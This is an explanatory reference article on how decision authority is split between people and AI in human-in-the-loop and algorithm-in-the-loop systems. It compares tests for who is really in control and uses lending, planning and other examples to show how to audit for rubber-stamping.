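# Roles of humans and AI in human-in-the-loop and algorithm-in-the-loop systems

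## What do "human-in-the-loop" and "algorithm-in-the-loop" mean?

"Human-in-the-loop" and "algorithm-in-the-loop" describe two ways of splitting decisions between people and software. In this reference, a human-in-the-loop system is one in which an AI decides ordinary cases and people contribute at set points. In an algorithm-in-the-loop system, a person decides with support from an algorithm or AI. Other authors use "human-in-the-loop" in a sense incompatible with the one used here.

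*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases that look alike at first. In the first, an AI system recommends videos. People correct its unsuitable suggestions, and some deliberately give it bad corrections. The system recalculates using all of this feedback and picks the next video itself. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient for pain from a knee injury. An AI system flags the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She might keep the prescription because the pain is acute and has to come first, or change it because she hadn't known about the diabetes.

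In both cases, information passes back and forth between person and machine. But the physician decides what her patient takes and would go on treating patients without the AI, while the viewer doesn't decide what the recommender shows next.

### The loop

The loop is the cycle that a system repeats as it acts on the world. It observes, decides, acts, and then observes the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the three functions sensing, decision-making and intervention. Systems that learn also use the result to change how they decide next time. A video recommender, for example, records what people watch, scores the videos it could show, shows one, and adjusts its scoring based on what the viewer does.

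Loops run at very different speeds. In an example from *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a company's managers may collect data for years before deciding to expand into a new country. A recommender completes its loop in moments. The speed limits what a person can do, since nobody can approve decisions that arrive faster than they can read them. Loops also sit inside other loops. When a delivery company offers its drivers a bonus for reaching a target, the company's loop acts on the drivers, who still make their own decisions as they drive.

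Being "in the loop" means having some part in this cycle, but the phrase does not specify which part. The human could be a person who labels training data, contributing to the learning step, or a person who approves a missile launch, controlling the acting step.

### Where the phrase came from

Engineers studied people as parts of control systems long before machine learning became common. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The operator answered for a system that automation mostly ran. In simulation, "human-in-the-loop" means that a live person takes part, such as a pilot in a flight simulator or an air traffic controller who directs simulated aircraft so that the US Federal Aviation Administration can test a new procedure. Because the person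 affects the outcome, nobody can repeat a run exactly.

The debate about autonomous weapons concerns who authorises force. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a human must start the attack, a human can abort it, or no human takes part.

Machine learning researchers mostly used "human-in-the-loop" to mean that people supplied the correct answers for the examples a model learned from. In active learning, a common technique, people label only the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain, which reduces the labelling work. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama et al., 2022) describes an early system, VizWiz, that extended this idea from training to live use. VizWiz answers visually impaired people's questions about images. It uses the answer from image recognition when confidence is high enough, and otherwise sends the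 question to paid online workers.

These histories have merged in AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace three lineages of the agent user's role. Aviation contributed the duty to prevent unintended harm, autonomous weapons the duty to authorise consequential actions, and machine learning the practice of training models on what people do. Somebody who clicks "approve" when a coding agent asks to run a command may be guarding against harm, authorising an action and supplying training data all at once, probably without thinking of it that way.

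### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on control and autonomy often place the person by preposition. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give definitions for aircraft and spacecraft:

- With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory.
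- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person receives status updates and gives it guidance. This suits work that moves too fast for human decisions, or where nobody needs to approve every step.
- With the human out of the loop, the system observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. Hobbs and Li suggest this where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

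Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use "out of the loop" to describe operators who have lost track of what an automated system is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses partial automation as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce "out-of-the-loop performance problems". Mitchell and colleagues explain that operators change from active participants into passive receivers of information and understand the situation less well, yet must still be ready to step in at critical moments. An operator with a formal role in the loop can therefore still be out of it in this sense.

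### Levels of automation

An older scheme, a ten-step scale of automation, makes finer distinctions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

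At level 1, the person does everything without help from the computer. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

If the human does not respond, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system acts. The human is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10.

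Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but according to the textbook, the 1978 report was never meant to. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later offered a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can have its own level, which a single number for the whole system would hide. The physician's AI, for example, might gather and analyse the patient's records with almost no human help while the choice of drug stays near the bottom of the scale.

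The scale does not measure whose judgement prevails. Two clerks who use the same level 5 system have the same formal authority. But if one reads each suggestion and rejects a third of them, while the other approves a hundred an hour without reading any, only the first is deciding anything.

### Algorithm-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) gives the name "algorithm-in-the-loop" to cases like the physician's. It examines risk assessments in American criminal courts, which are statistical tools that estimate whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a court date or be rearrested. The tool produces a score and the judge decides. Green and Chen observed that human-in-the-loop methods use people for tasks algorithms do poorly, such as making sense of unstructured data, whereas the courts were using algorithms for tasks people do poorly,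 such as finding patterns in large datasets. They reversed the phrase to reflect this. A few earlier studies had used "algorithm-in-the-loop" about simulation and modelling, but not as the counterpart of human-in-the-loop.

In a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, they define this kind of decision making as one in which machine learning models inform people and a person makes the final decision. Their examples include judges who use risk scores in sentencing, city health departments that use algorithms to prioritise inspections, and banks that use models to manage credit risk.

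With the new name, Green and Chen also argued that researchers should study how people use a tool's predictions, not just how accurate the tool is. When a judge makes the decision, the tool's accuracy affects defendants only through what the judge does with its predictions, so testing the tool alone doesn't show its effect on them. Green and Chen had some evidence for this from an experiment in which laypeople who saw the tool's predictions still predicted less accurately than the tool did.

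"AI-in-the-loop" is a later name for the same reversal of roles. Natarajan and colleagues use it for systems in which the human is in control and the AI provides support, and they argue that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are really AI-in-the-loop. The support they describe can include more than a score. The AI may summarise information from several sources, then list the permissible actions with their likely consequences. The division of authority is the same as in algorithm-in-the-loop systems, so this report uses the two terms interchangeably.

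### Two incompatible uses of "human-in-the-loop"

"Human-in-the-loop" has two meanings. Green and Chen, Natarajan and colleagues, and Kashima and colleagues use it for systems in which the AI takes the initiative and people supply information or corrections. Hobbs and Li use it for systems in which nothing happens until a person approves it, and much of the writing on weapons uses the phrase in a similar way. Neither meaning is a stricter version of the other, and they classify the two opening cases in opposite ways.

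| System | If the phrase means "the AI decides and people help" | If the phrase means "a person must approve every action" |
|---|---|---|
| Video recommender that people correct | Human-in-the-loop | Not human-in-the-loop: videos go out without anyone's approval |
| Physician whom an AI warns | Not human-in-the-loop: this is algorithm-in-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop |

Sometimes both meanings fit the same system, which may be why people so often miss the conflict. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection as human-in-the-loop, in which the AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. If the bank blocks nothing until an employee has confirmed the flag, the blocking also fits Hobbs and Li's definition. But presumably the AI lets most payments through without anyone reviewing or approving them.

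Mitchell and colleagues define human-in-the-loop broadly, as any approach in which people actively participate in a system's operation, whether they give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. This reasonably describes how people now use the term, but it doesn't distinguish the recommender from the physician, and the ambiguity causes practical problems. A company that promises its customers "a human in the loop" may mean that contractors correct a sample of the model's errors every month, while the customers think somebody will look at their case.

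This reference uses "human-in-the-loop" in the first sense, for a system in which the AI is in charge of the ordinary case and people contribute at set points. This makes the term a true opposite of "algorithm-in-the-loop", so the pair divides systems by who decides. Whether decisions require human approval is a separate fact about a system, so this reference uses separate words for it. A gate is a human step without which no decision can take effect, and a switch is a human power to stop or change a decision that would otherwise take effect by itself. These two words fully preserve Hobbs and Li's distinction. The drawback is that readers from defence are used to a different meaning of "human-in-the-loop".

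### Primary and secondary party

The party in charge, or primary party, is the human or AI whose judgement decides ordinary cases. The secondary party advises the primary party, sorts cases for it, reviews its decisions or takes over from it. In the video recommender, the AI is primary and the people who correct it are secondary. In the clinic, the human is primary and the AI is secondary.

The definition is based on who decides ordinary cases, because nearly every system has exceptions. A recommender's owner can remove a video by hand, and a hospital may let software block a plainly lethal dose, but the recommender still selects most videos and clinicians still choose most doses.

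Being primary also doesn't mean being right more often, being legally responsible or signing the form last. In 2011 Kentucky began to require that a risk assessment inform every pretrial release decision. Green and Chen report from an earlier study that the tool recommended immediate release without a money condition for 90% of defendants. The actual rate of such release rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. The judges were plainly the primary party, whether or not their policy was better than the tool's. If they had signed whatever the tool recommended, the paperwork would have looked much the same, but the tool would have been primary.

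Some arrangements are hard to classify as either. Kashima and colleagues describe "teaming", in which people and AI support each other and work on a problem together, and "hybrid intelligence", in which each also learns from the other over time. In such close collaboration, it may be impossible to say whose judgement settled the matter. It often helps to ask about a smaller decision, because a party is primary only for a particular decision. Natarajan and colleagues make a similar point when they call the two kinds of system nested. They would leave medical diagnosis as a whole, which is open-ended, to a physician with AI support. Spotting harmful drug interactions is a well-defined task within diagnosis, which they would give to an AI with human help. The same clinic can thus contain both kinds of system, with the physician primary for the prescription and the AI primary for the list of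 interactions she checks before writing it.

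## How can you tell which kind of system you have?

The people who run a system can be wrong about whether humans or software make the decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers thought the software supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the software was making those decisions.

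Asking whether a human was "in the loop" wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because a manager did click the button. *Humanwashing* (2026) attributes this problem to the metaphor. Engineers can extend a robot's physical control circuit to include a person, but a decision system has no such circuit, so calling a person "in" or "on" the loop reveals little about who controls the decision.

Three tests use more definite criteria. The control test is based on who makes the decision, the necessity test on whether a decision can take effect without a person, and the computation test on how far a person's input can change the result. The tests sometimes classify the same system differently.

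### The control test

Natarajan and colleagues ask who has the authority to decide, and they add a clue, which is whether the process would exist without the AI, as the physician's would. They also sort tasks from six fields into those to automate with human help and those to leave to people with AI support. Three of the fields look like this:

| Field | AI decides, people help | A person decides, AI helps |
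|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease: the AI analyses patient data such as MRI scans and detects anomalies | Treatment plan: the physician chooses among plans the AI generates and adapts one |
| Finance | Fraud detection: the AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them | Investment advice: the adviser sets the strategy, using the AI's market analyses |
| Education | Grading: the AI gives feedback on common mistakes, while the instructor sets the policy and reviews uncertain cases | Curriculum updates: teachers adapt lessons, using the AI's analyses of how students are learning |

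The table contains views on how best to do each task, so you can't use it to classify a particular hospital's or school's system. If a neurologist reads every scan herself before consulting the AI, she is the primary party for that diagnosis, regardless of the recommendation in the table.

Every field has entries in both columns because, as the previous section explained, one kind of system can contain the other. In software engineering, Natarajan and colleagues would leave the overall work to an engineer and automate well-defined parts of it, such as scanning code for vulnerabilities. Similarly, you can usually say who decides whether a particular scan counts as abnormal, but no single answer covers a whole hospital.

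Whether a process could exist without AI is a weaker clue than who has authority over the decision. Teachers graded essays and banks caught fraud long before machine learning, yet both processes are in the automated column. It is more useful to ask who would decide tomorrow's cases if the AI failed tonight, and whether they could keep up. The physician would lose a warning but could still decide. A bank that screens millions of payments would probably have to let them through unscreened or hold them all.

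The kind of system you have can also change over time. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how people keep full control in early systems and authority shifts towards the AI agent as it gains the ability to act. A coding assistant that only proposes the next line leaves the programmer in the primary role. If the same assistant gets permission to edit files and run commands, it may make most of the routine choices while the programmer reviews the outcome, even if nobody's job title changes.

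### The necessity test

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) looks at cause and effect rather than authority. In the paper's terms, a person with a "gate" is in the loop and a person with a "switch" is on the loop. A person has a gate if no path through the process leads to an effective decision without them. They have a switch if the process reaches an effective decision without them on every default path, meaning any path it follows when nobody outside it intervenes.

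The word "effective" determines how to classify a system when the person who signs off pays little attention. Suppose payroll software calculates wages, but the company pays nobody until a manager signs. The manager is a gate, even if she has never refused. If the wages instead go out at midnight unless she objects, she is a switch, even if she reads every line. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-step scale of automation. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, although on the scale it is only one more step.

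A person who can stop a decision but watches and lets it pass has not caused that decision. Baum and Laux don't conclude that her watching is useless, since she would have stopped a bad decision, and much of good oversight consists of this. But when she lets every decision pass, the decisions are the same as they would have been without her, so you can't tell from the record of decisions alone whether she was watching.

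A switch is also only as good as its timing. Baum and Laux distinguish three:

- In synchronous correction, the person can intervene before the decision takes effect. Someone who watches a live dashboard can do this, and so can someone who reviews the day's decisions in a batch before their release. The delay doesn't matter as long as the decision is still waiting.
- In asynchronous correction, the person reviews decisions after they have taken effect, perhaps from a weekly log, and changes how the system treats later cases.
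- In anticipatory correction, the person sets limits on what the system may do before it runs, then revises them in light of how it behaves. The possibility of revision separates this from ordinary design, along with the fact that the limits apply to a live process in a particular setting.

Only synchronous correction can change the current decision. A company that says "our staff can correct the AI" may mean any of the three kinds of correction, and the difference matters to a customer the system has just refused.

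One person can hold several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change, so she is a gate for lane changes. The car picks its own route, but she can override it, so she is a switch for routing. The car brakes in emergencies faster than she could react, so her only influence on emergency braking is anticipatory, if she can adjust its sensitivity.

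Someone who combines roles may find it hard to keep enough distance to judge the process, because it can't run unless they act. Baum and Laux suggest having a second, independent person look at patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to flag when the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They don't claim that either measure removes this difficulty.

### Why the physician is "in the loop" on one test only

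Under the necessity test, the physician is in the loop, because there is no prescription until she writes one. Baum and Laux classify a judge who sees a risk score before sentencing the same way. Under the control test, the physician and the judge are both primary, so their systems are algorithm-in-the-loop.

Both classifications are correct. The necessity test shows that the prescription can't be issued without the physician, but not whose judgement it reflects. The clerk in the previous section who approves a hundred suggestions an hour without reading them is just as necessary by this test.

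The reverse can also happen, though it is presumably rarer. For example, a news site's software might publish its own headline for each article after ten minutes unless an editor changes it, and the editor might rewrite nearly all of them in time. Although she can only override the software, she is the primary party because her judgement usually determines the headline.

### The computation test

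In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow their test from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the person is the oracle. The whole system is a program *T* running with a function *f*, which gives the person's answer to each question. The only assumption is that the designer can't predict these answers, which may be wrong or inconsistent, and has to build a program that copes with them.

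The important idea is a "real query". A question to the person is real if the computation can branch at that point and more than one final result is still possible after it. Stopping the machine doesn't count as a result. Chiodo and colleagues then define three types of system, which they illustrate with software that plans a car journey:

- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries. It computes a total function, meaning that it can turn every input into a result by itself, and the person can only stop it. The driver enters a destination, the software gives one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
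- In endpoint action, the program does its work, asks exactly one real query and gives the answer as its result. This is a many-one reduction, in which the program reduces the whole problem to one question for the oracle. The software offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable, and the driver picks.
- In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, and nobody can say beforehand how many it will need. This is a Turing reduction, in which the program may consult the oracle repeatedly and use each answer to choose the next question. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The software asks when, then what she needs to bring, then whether anyone is coming along, and may end up suggesting the train.

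You can't tell the types apart just by counting the questions. Software that always asks the same five questions could put them all on one form, so it is mathematically close to a system that asks a single big question. Whether a question is real can also depend on the questions before it. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a program that has to find a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. The answer rules out no value of *n*, so this question isn't real. The program then asks whether *k* is even, and the two answers together determine whether *n* is odd or even. The question about *k* is real, but only because the program had already asked about *m*.

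This test and the necessity test give different results for people who can only approve or refuse. An example is an officer whose consent is required to launch a missile but who has no say over the target. Baum and Laux would call her a gate. Under Chiodo and colleagues' definitions she is a trivial monitor, because she can stop the machine but can't replace a bad plan with a better one. "Trivial" here describes her effect on the calculation, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop may be crucial for safety.

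The test works best for systems in which the software runs the process and calls on the person. In the clinic, the physician runs the process and the software interrupts her. You can still apply the test to the interruption. When the warning appears, her only real choice is whether to keep or change the prescription, and her decision is final, so this is endpoint action. But this classification leaves out everything she did before the warning appeared.

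It is also hard to prove which type a system belongs to. Although it is easy to show that a person is present, proving that the program always asks them a meaningful question requires ruling out every path on which it doesn't. Chiodo and colleagues warn of systems that ask for a human judgement and then ignore it, and of systems that ask questions the machine could have answered itself, such as "what is 1+1?".

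### A lender under all three tests

Consider an invented lender whose software scores 1,000 loan applications a month from 0 to 100.

- 550 applicants score 70 or more. The software approves them, and the lender pays out a day later unless a loan officer cancels.
- 300 applicants score below 40. The software refuses them and no officer sees the file.
- 150 applicants score in between. The software recommends approval or refusal. Nothing happens until an officer either signs the recommendation or replaces it with the opposite decision.

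| Score | Control test | Necessity test | Computation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The software decides | The officer is a switch | Trivial monitoring |
| Middle | The officer decides, at least on paper | The officer is a gate | Endpoint action, at least on paper |
| Low | The software decides | No gate and no switch | A total function, with nobody able to stop it |

Across the whole business, the software decides 850 of the 1,000 applications, so it is the primary party and this is a human-in-the-loop system. The necessity test can't classify the business as a whole. The officer isn't in the loop, because high scorers get their loans without her. She isn't on the loop either, because Baum and Laux's definition requires every default path to produce a decision, and an application with a middling score waits until she signs. Baum and Laux note that the classification depends on how you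 divide up the process, and here you have to divide it by score.

Nobody corrects decisions about the low scorers in time, but people may still influence the system. A credit manager who reads a monthly report on refusals is doing asynchronous correction. If she then lowers the cut-off from 40 to 35, she is correcting future decisions in advance. Neither helps an applicant who scored 37 last month unless the lender reopens that applicant's case.

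The entry for high scorers depends on whether the lender records a cancelled payment as a refusal. If it does, the officer has changed the result, and her decision is a real query. If cancelling only halts the payment, she can only stop the machine. The two may look identical to the applicant, who gets no loan either way, so it's worth checking what the system does with the file afterwards.

Whether the one-day window is long enough also depends on the workload. At 550 approvals a month, or about 25 per working day, an officer who did nothing else could spend almost twenty minutes on each. If the business grew a hundredfold and still employed one officer, she would have 11 or 12 seconds for each. She could still cancel any approval, but she wouldn't have time to review most applications meaningfully.

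### What a 98% agreement rate leaves open

The table says that the officer decides the middling applications "on paper" because the tests so far have looked only at formal control, meaning what the rules allow each party to do. Actual control depends on whose judgement the decisions follow. Suppose the officer signs 98 of 100 recommendations unchanged. It's tempting to conclude that the software is really in charge, but two very different officers could produce that number. Suppose that each forms her own view of every file before she sees the recommendation:

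| Out of 100 files | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Her own view matches the recommendation | 98 | 80 |
| Her own view differs | 2 | 20 |
| She differs and keeps her own view | 2 | 2 |
| She differs and gives way | 0 | 18 |
| Recommendations signed | 98 | 98 |

Officer A kept to her own judgement every time she disagreed with the software. The two assess files in much the same way, and she would make the same 100 decisions without it. Officer B deferred to the software in 18 of her 20 disagreements, so the software is primary for her files, even though she reads them all. A third officer who read nothing and turned down two applications at random would also score 98.

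You can tell whether the officer or the software is in charge only from the cases where they disagree, because when they agree, the decision would be the same either way. An overall agreement rate is weak evidence of who is in charge, since it mostly counts agreements.

Officer B's files also belong in a different row of the computation test. Chiodo and colleagues describe a bank that accepts every applicant above a certain credit score and rejects the rest. This system is trivial monitoring, although on paper the bank takes the score and makes its own decision, which would be endpoint action. Anybody could write the bank's rule into the software, so the system computes a total function. The same is true when an officer signs whatever she gets.

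A low agreement rate wouldn't tell you which kind of system you have either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's output, but cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. Officers told to overturn one recommendation in five could meet that target without opening a file.

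Averages can also hide differences between cases. In a case study from the ICO, hiring software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he only reviews the green candidates and some of the amber ones properly. He glances at the red ones before rejecting them, which the ICO counts as rubber-stamping. He therefore has actual control over some applications but not others. For the same reason, the lender needs to calculate its figures separately for recommendations to approve and recommendations to refuse.

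### Data that would settle it

The most direct evidence is the officer's own view of a file, recorded before she sees the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such first decisions to measure reliance on AI. Among cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, it calculates how often the person switched, separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Switching mostly when the AI is right means the person is weighing its advice, while switching equally often in both cases means they are just following it.

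A lender would find it difficult to work out whether the person or the algorithm was right when they disagreed. The lender learns whether an approval was right only after months or years of repayments, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But it can still count how often each one's choice became the final decision, which is enough to tell which is primary.

Recording a first view also changes how the reviewer works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a remedy for rubber-stamping, along with asking for a written reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. An officer who has recorded a view may defend it more firmly than she normally would, so the measurement could make her look more independent than she usually is. *Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem with a method for data without first decisions, which compares people who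 got the AI's advice with people who didn't. If 6 of 10 officers working alone would refuse an application that the software recommends approving, but only 1 of 10 refuses it after seeing the recommendation, then the recommendation changed five of the six decisions it could have changed, or 83%.

Even a person's first view of a case may be less independent than it looks. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that her sense of danger has come to match the system's. A loan officer who has used software scores for ten years might likewise agree with the software on a new file because she learned from it what a bad risk looks like. I would still call her primary, since she makes the decisions and would continue to make them without the software, but she is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

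If the software is good, genuine disagreements may be too rare to measure, but the lender can create some by planting errors. It might add 50 files whose recommendation contradicts the documents, such as an approval for someone whose payslips show half the stated income. An officer who signs 98% of the genuine recommendations but only 10% of the planted ones is basing her decisions on the file. If she also signs 95% of the planted ones, she is following the recommendation. The lender would have to catch these decisions before they reached any applicant. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, lists a similar exercise, called "mystery shopping", as an option.

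*EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test, in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. The second figure matters because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off, so a lender that plants only large errors will overestimate how well its loan officer catches mistakes. The experts also revised their own ratings about as often after planted errors (21%) as after correct outputs (17%). Flagging a problem is therefore different from changing a decision, and the lender should measure the decisions the officer signs.

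An officer's own account of whether she checks properly isn't reliable, though asking her would take less work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often still highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. These people felt they were checking, and most officers would presumably report the same in good faith.

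Time per case is useful evidence mainly at the extremes. Nobody can read a twelve-page application in four seconds, so an officer who routinely signs them that fast isn't actually in control. Longer times prove much less, since the file may have been open while the officer was doing something else. Working faster doesn't prove carelessness either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A more telling sign might be whether the officer slows down for difficult files, since someone making up her own mind probably would.

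### A human-led system in UK planning offices

*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a real case where these questions apply, an AI system for UK planning offices. Planning law requires local authorities to publish the documents in planning applications, and data protection law requires them to protect the personal information in those documents, so officers spend a lot of time redacting. The system fills in details such as a document's title and date, lists names, addresses and signatures that may need redacting, and marks features such as the north arrow on site plans. The officer confirms or corrects the details and approves each redaction, and no action takes effect without that approval. Four authorities began a pilot in autumn 2025.

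Malmqvist and Barber call this AI-in-the-loop, and in principle all three tests support them. The officer decides, and she did this work before the AI existed. Every redaction needs her approval. She can replace a wrong date instead of only rejecting it, so she has a real choice.

In a controlled trial before the pilot, users accepted 92% of the suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. Like the loan officer's 98%, these figures have two possible explanations. The suggestions may have been good and the users careful, with the time saved coming from less typing, or the users may have stopped reading closely. Malmqvist and Barber state that the figures don't come from live use, so they can't be used to determine how officers behave with a real backlog.

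In the trial, the software found 96% of the personal information overall but only 92% of the signatures. When it misses a signature, the list of suggested redactions gives the officer nothing to approve or reject, so she'll catch the miss only if she reads the document itself. If she works from the list alone, the software has in effect decided to publish that signature, even though the system's designers required human approval for every action. The risk to the public comes mostly from these misses. The pilot authorities could measure how often officers catch them by adding documents with signatures that the software is known to miss and counting how many the officers redact.

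### A procedure for classifying a system

1. Name one decision and one group of cases. "Which applicants with middling scores get a loan" will work, and "lending" won't.
2. Write down what happens if no person acts. If nothing takes effect, the person is a gate. If the decision goes ahead, find out whether anybody can stop or change it in time, and whether their workload lets them look. If so, that person is a switch.
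3. List what the person can do besides stopping the process. Check that the system uses the answer, and look for cases that never reach the person at all.
4. Collect cases in which the person and the AI disagree, using views that the person recorded before seeing the AI's. If there are too few, plant some errors. Count whose judgement took effect. That party is primary for this group of cases. If the count is close to even, report the count and don't force a label.
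5. Repeat this for the other groups. The party that settles most of the cases is primary for the system as a whole, but keep the separate results, because a person whose case falls in the smaller group will want to know about that one.
6. Do it again when the software gains new permissions, the number of cases rises sharply or the staff changes.

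## What roles can humans and AI play?

You can know which party is primary without knowing what the other party does. The loan officer in the previous section decided some applications, could cancel others and never saw the rest. The lender's software decided most applications and determined which ones reached her.

Four roles cover much of the work around a decision. A triager sorts cases and determines who decides each one, or in what order. An appeals judge reconsiders a decision after someone contests it. A backup takes over when the primary party fails, stops or asks for help. An orchestrator divides a job into parts, assigns them to people or AI agents and combines the results. Either a person or software can fill each role:

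| Role | A person fills it | Software fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Triager | A programmer picks which bug reports to give a coding agent and which to fix herself | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks some actions, allows others and refers the rest to its user |
| Appeals judge | Meta's Oversight Board rules on some of the posts whose removal users contest, including posts that software removed | In Major League Baseball, a ball-tracking system rules on an umpire's ball or strike call when a player challenges it |
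| Backup | An airline pilot takes over when the autopilot malfunctions | Positive Train Control stops a train automatically to prevent an accident |
| Orchestrator | A programmer splits a new feature among several coding agents and merges their work | In Claude's Research feature, one AI agent splits a question among others and combines what they find |

The pilot and train examples appear in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how the law regulates systems that combine people and algorithms. Many people wouldn't consider Positive Train Control to be AI, since it enforces fixed rules about signals and speed, but it would play the same role if it used machine learning.

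The four names are a working set, not an established standard. *Standing On The Shoulders Of Paperclips* (Nebel, Speckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing accounts of AI's roles as inconsistent. Even the same word can refer to either the person or the AI. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out two schemes with a "consultant". In one, the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while in the other, it is a person whose views the AI asks for as it does the work.

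### What each role sees and changes

| Role | When it acts | What triggers it | Share of cases it sees | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triager | Before the decision | A case arrives | All or nearly all | Who decides the case, and how soon |
| Appeals judge | After the decision | Somebody contests it | Contested cases only | The decision, and sometimes the rule behind it |
| Backup | While the work is under way | A failure, a stop or a request for help | Few, unless the primary party often fails | Whatever remains to be decided or done |
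| Orchestrator | From the start of a job to the end | A job arrives that needs several workers | Every job it manages | Who does which part, and how the parts fit together |

The shares in the table follow from the definitions, but the actual numbers depend on the system. The lender's software sorts all 1,000 applications that month. If 15 of the 300 applicants with low scores complained about their refusals, an appeals judge would see 1.5% of the total. A human backup might see nothing for months, then receive a quarter of a month's applications when the software fails for a week. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many backups the lender needs.

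The roles differ mainly in whether they allocate work or respond to problems. Triagers and orchestrators allocate work whether or not anything has gone wrong. Appeals judges and backups act only after someone or something raises an objection or reports a failure.

Each kind of role can fail unnoticed in a different way. When a triager sends a difficult case to the wrong place, the person who should have received it doesn't know it exists. An appeals judge can correct only the mistakes that people bring to her. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a Michigan system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and charged them with fraud. If nobody replied, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%, but an appeals judge couldn't have helped people who didn't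 know there was anything to contest.

One piece of software can play two roles. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent that is unsure what its user wants sends a question to an orchestrator. The orchestrator acts as a triager, deciding whether to pass the question to a person, who acts as a backup. It can also call for a human review itself if costs mount or the agents behave unusually.

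### Roles outside the four

Five other roles are common:

- An adviser gives information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the primary party. The AI that warned the physician about diabetes is an adviser. People can be advisers too, for example when an AI agent asks its user which sources she trusts.
- An approver controls a gate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In the simpler one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, control returns to the user, who can change the action's details or add information before it runs. Only the second lets her repair a bad proposal.
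- A monitor watches a system as it runs and may have a switch to stop it.
- An auditor examines finished work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers.
- A labeller supplies the answers from which a model learns. According to Vats, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models*, large pretrained models have changed this role. Labellers used to annotate in bulk, and now act more as teachers who choose a few examples for a particular purpose. With so few examples, a narrow selection can reinforce biases that the model already has.

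Some of these roles are easy to confuse with the main four. An auditor and an appeals judge both look at past decisions, but the auditor chooses which ones to examine, while the appeals judge waits for a complaint. A monitor becomes a backup when she takes over the work.

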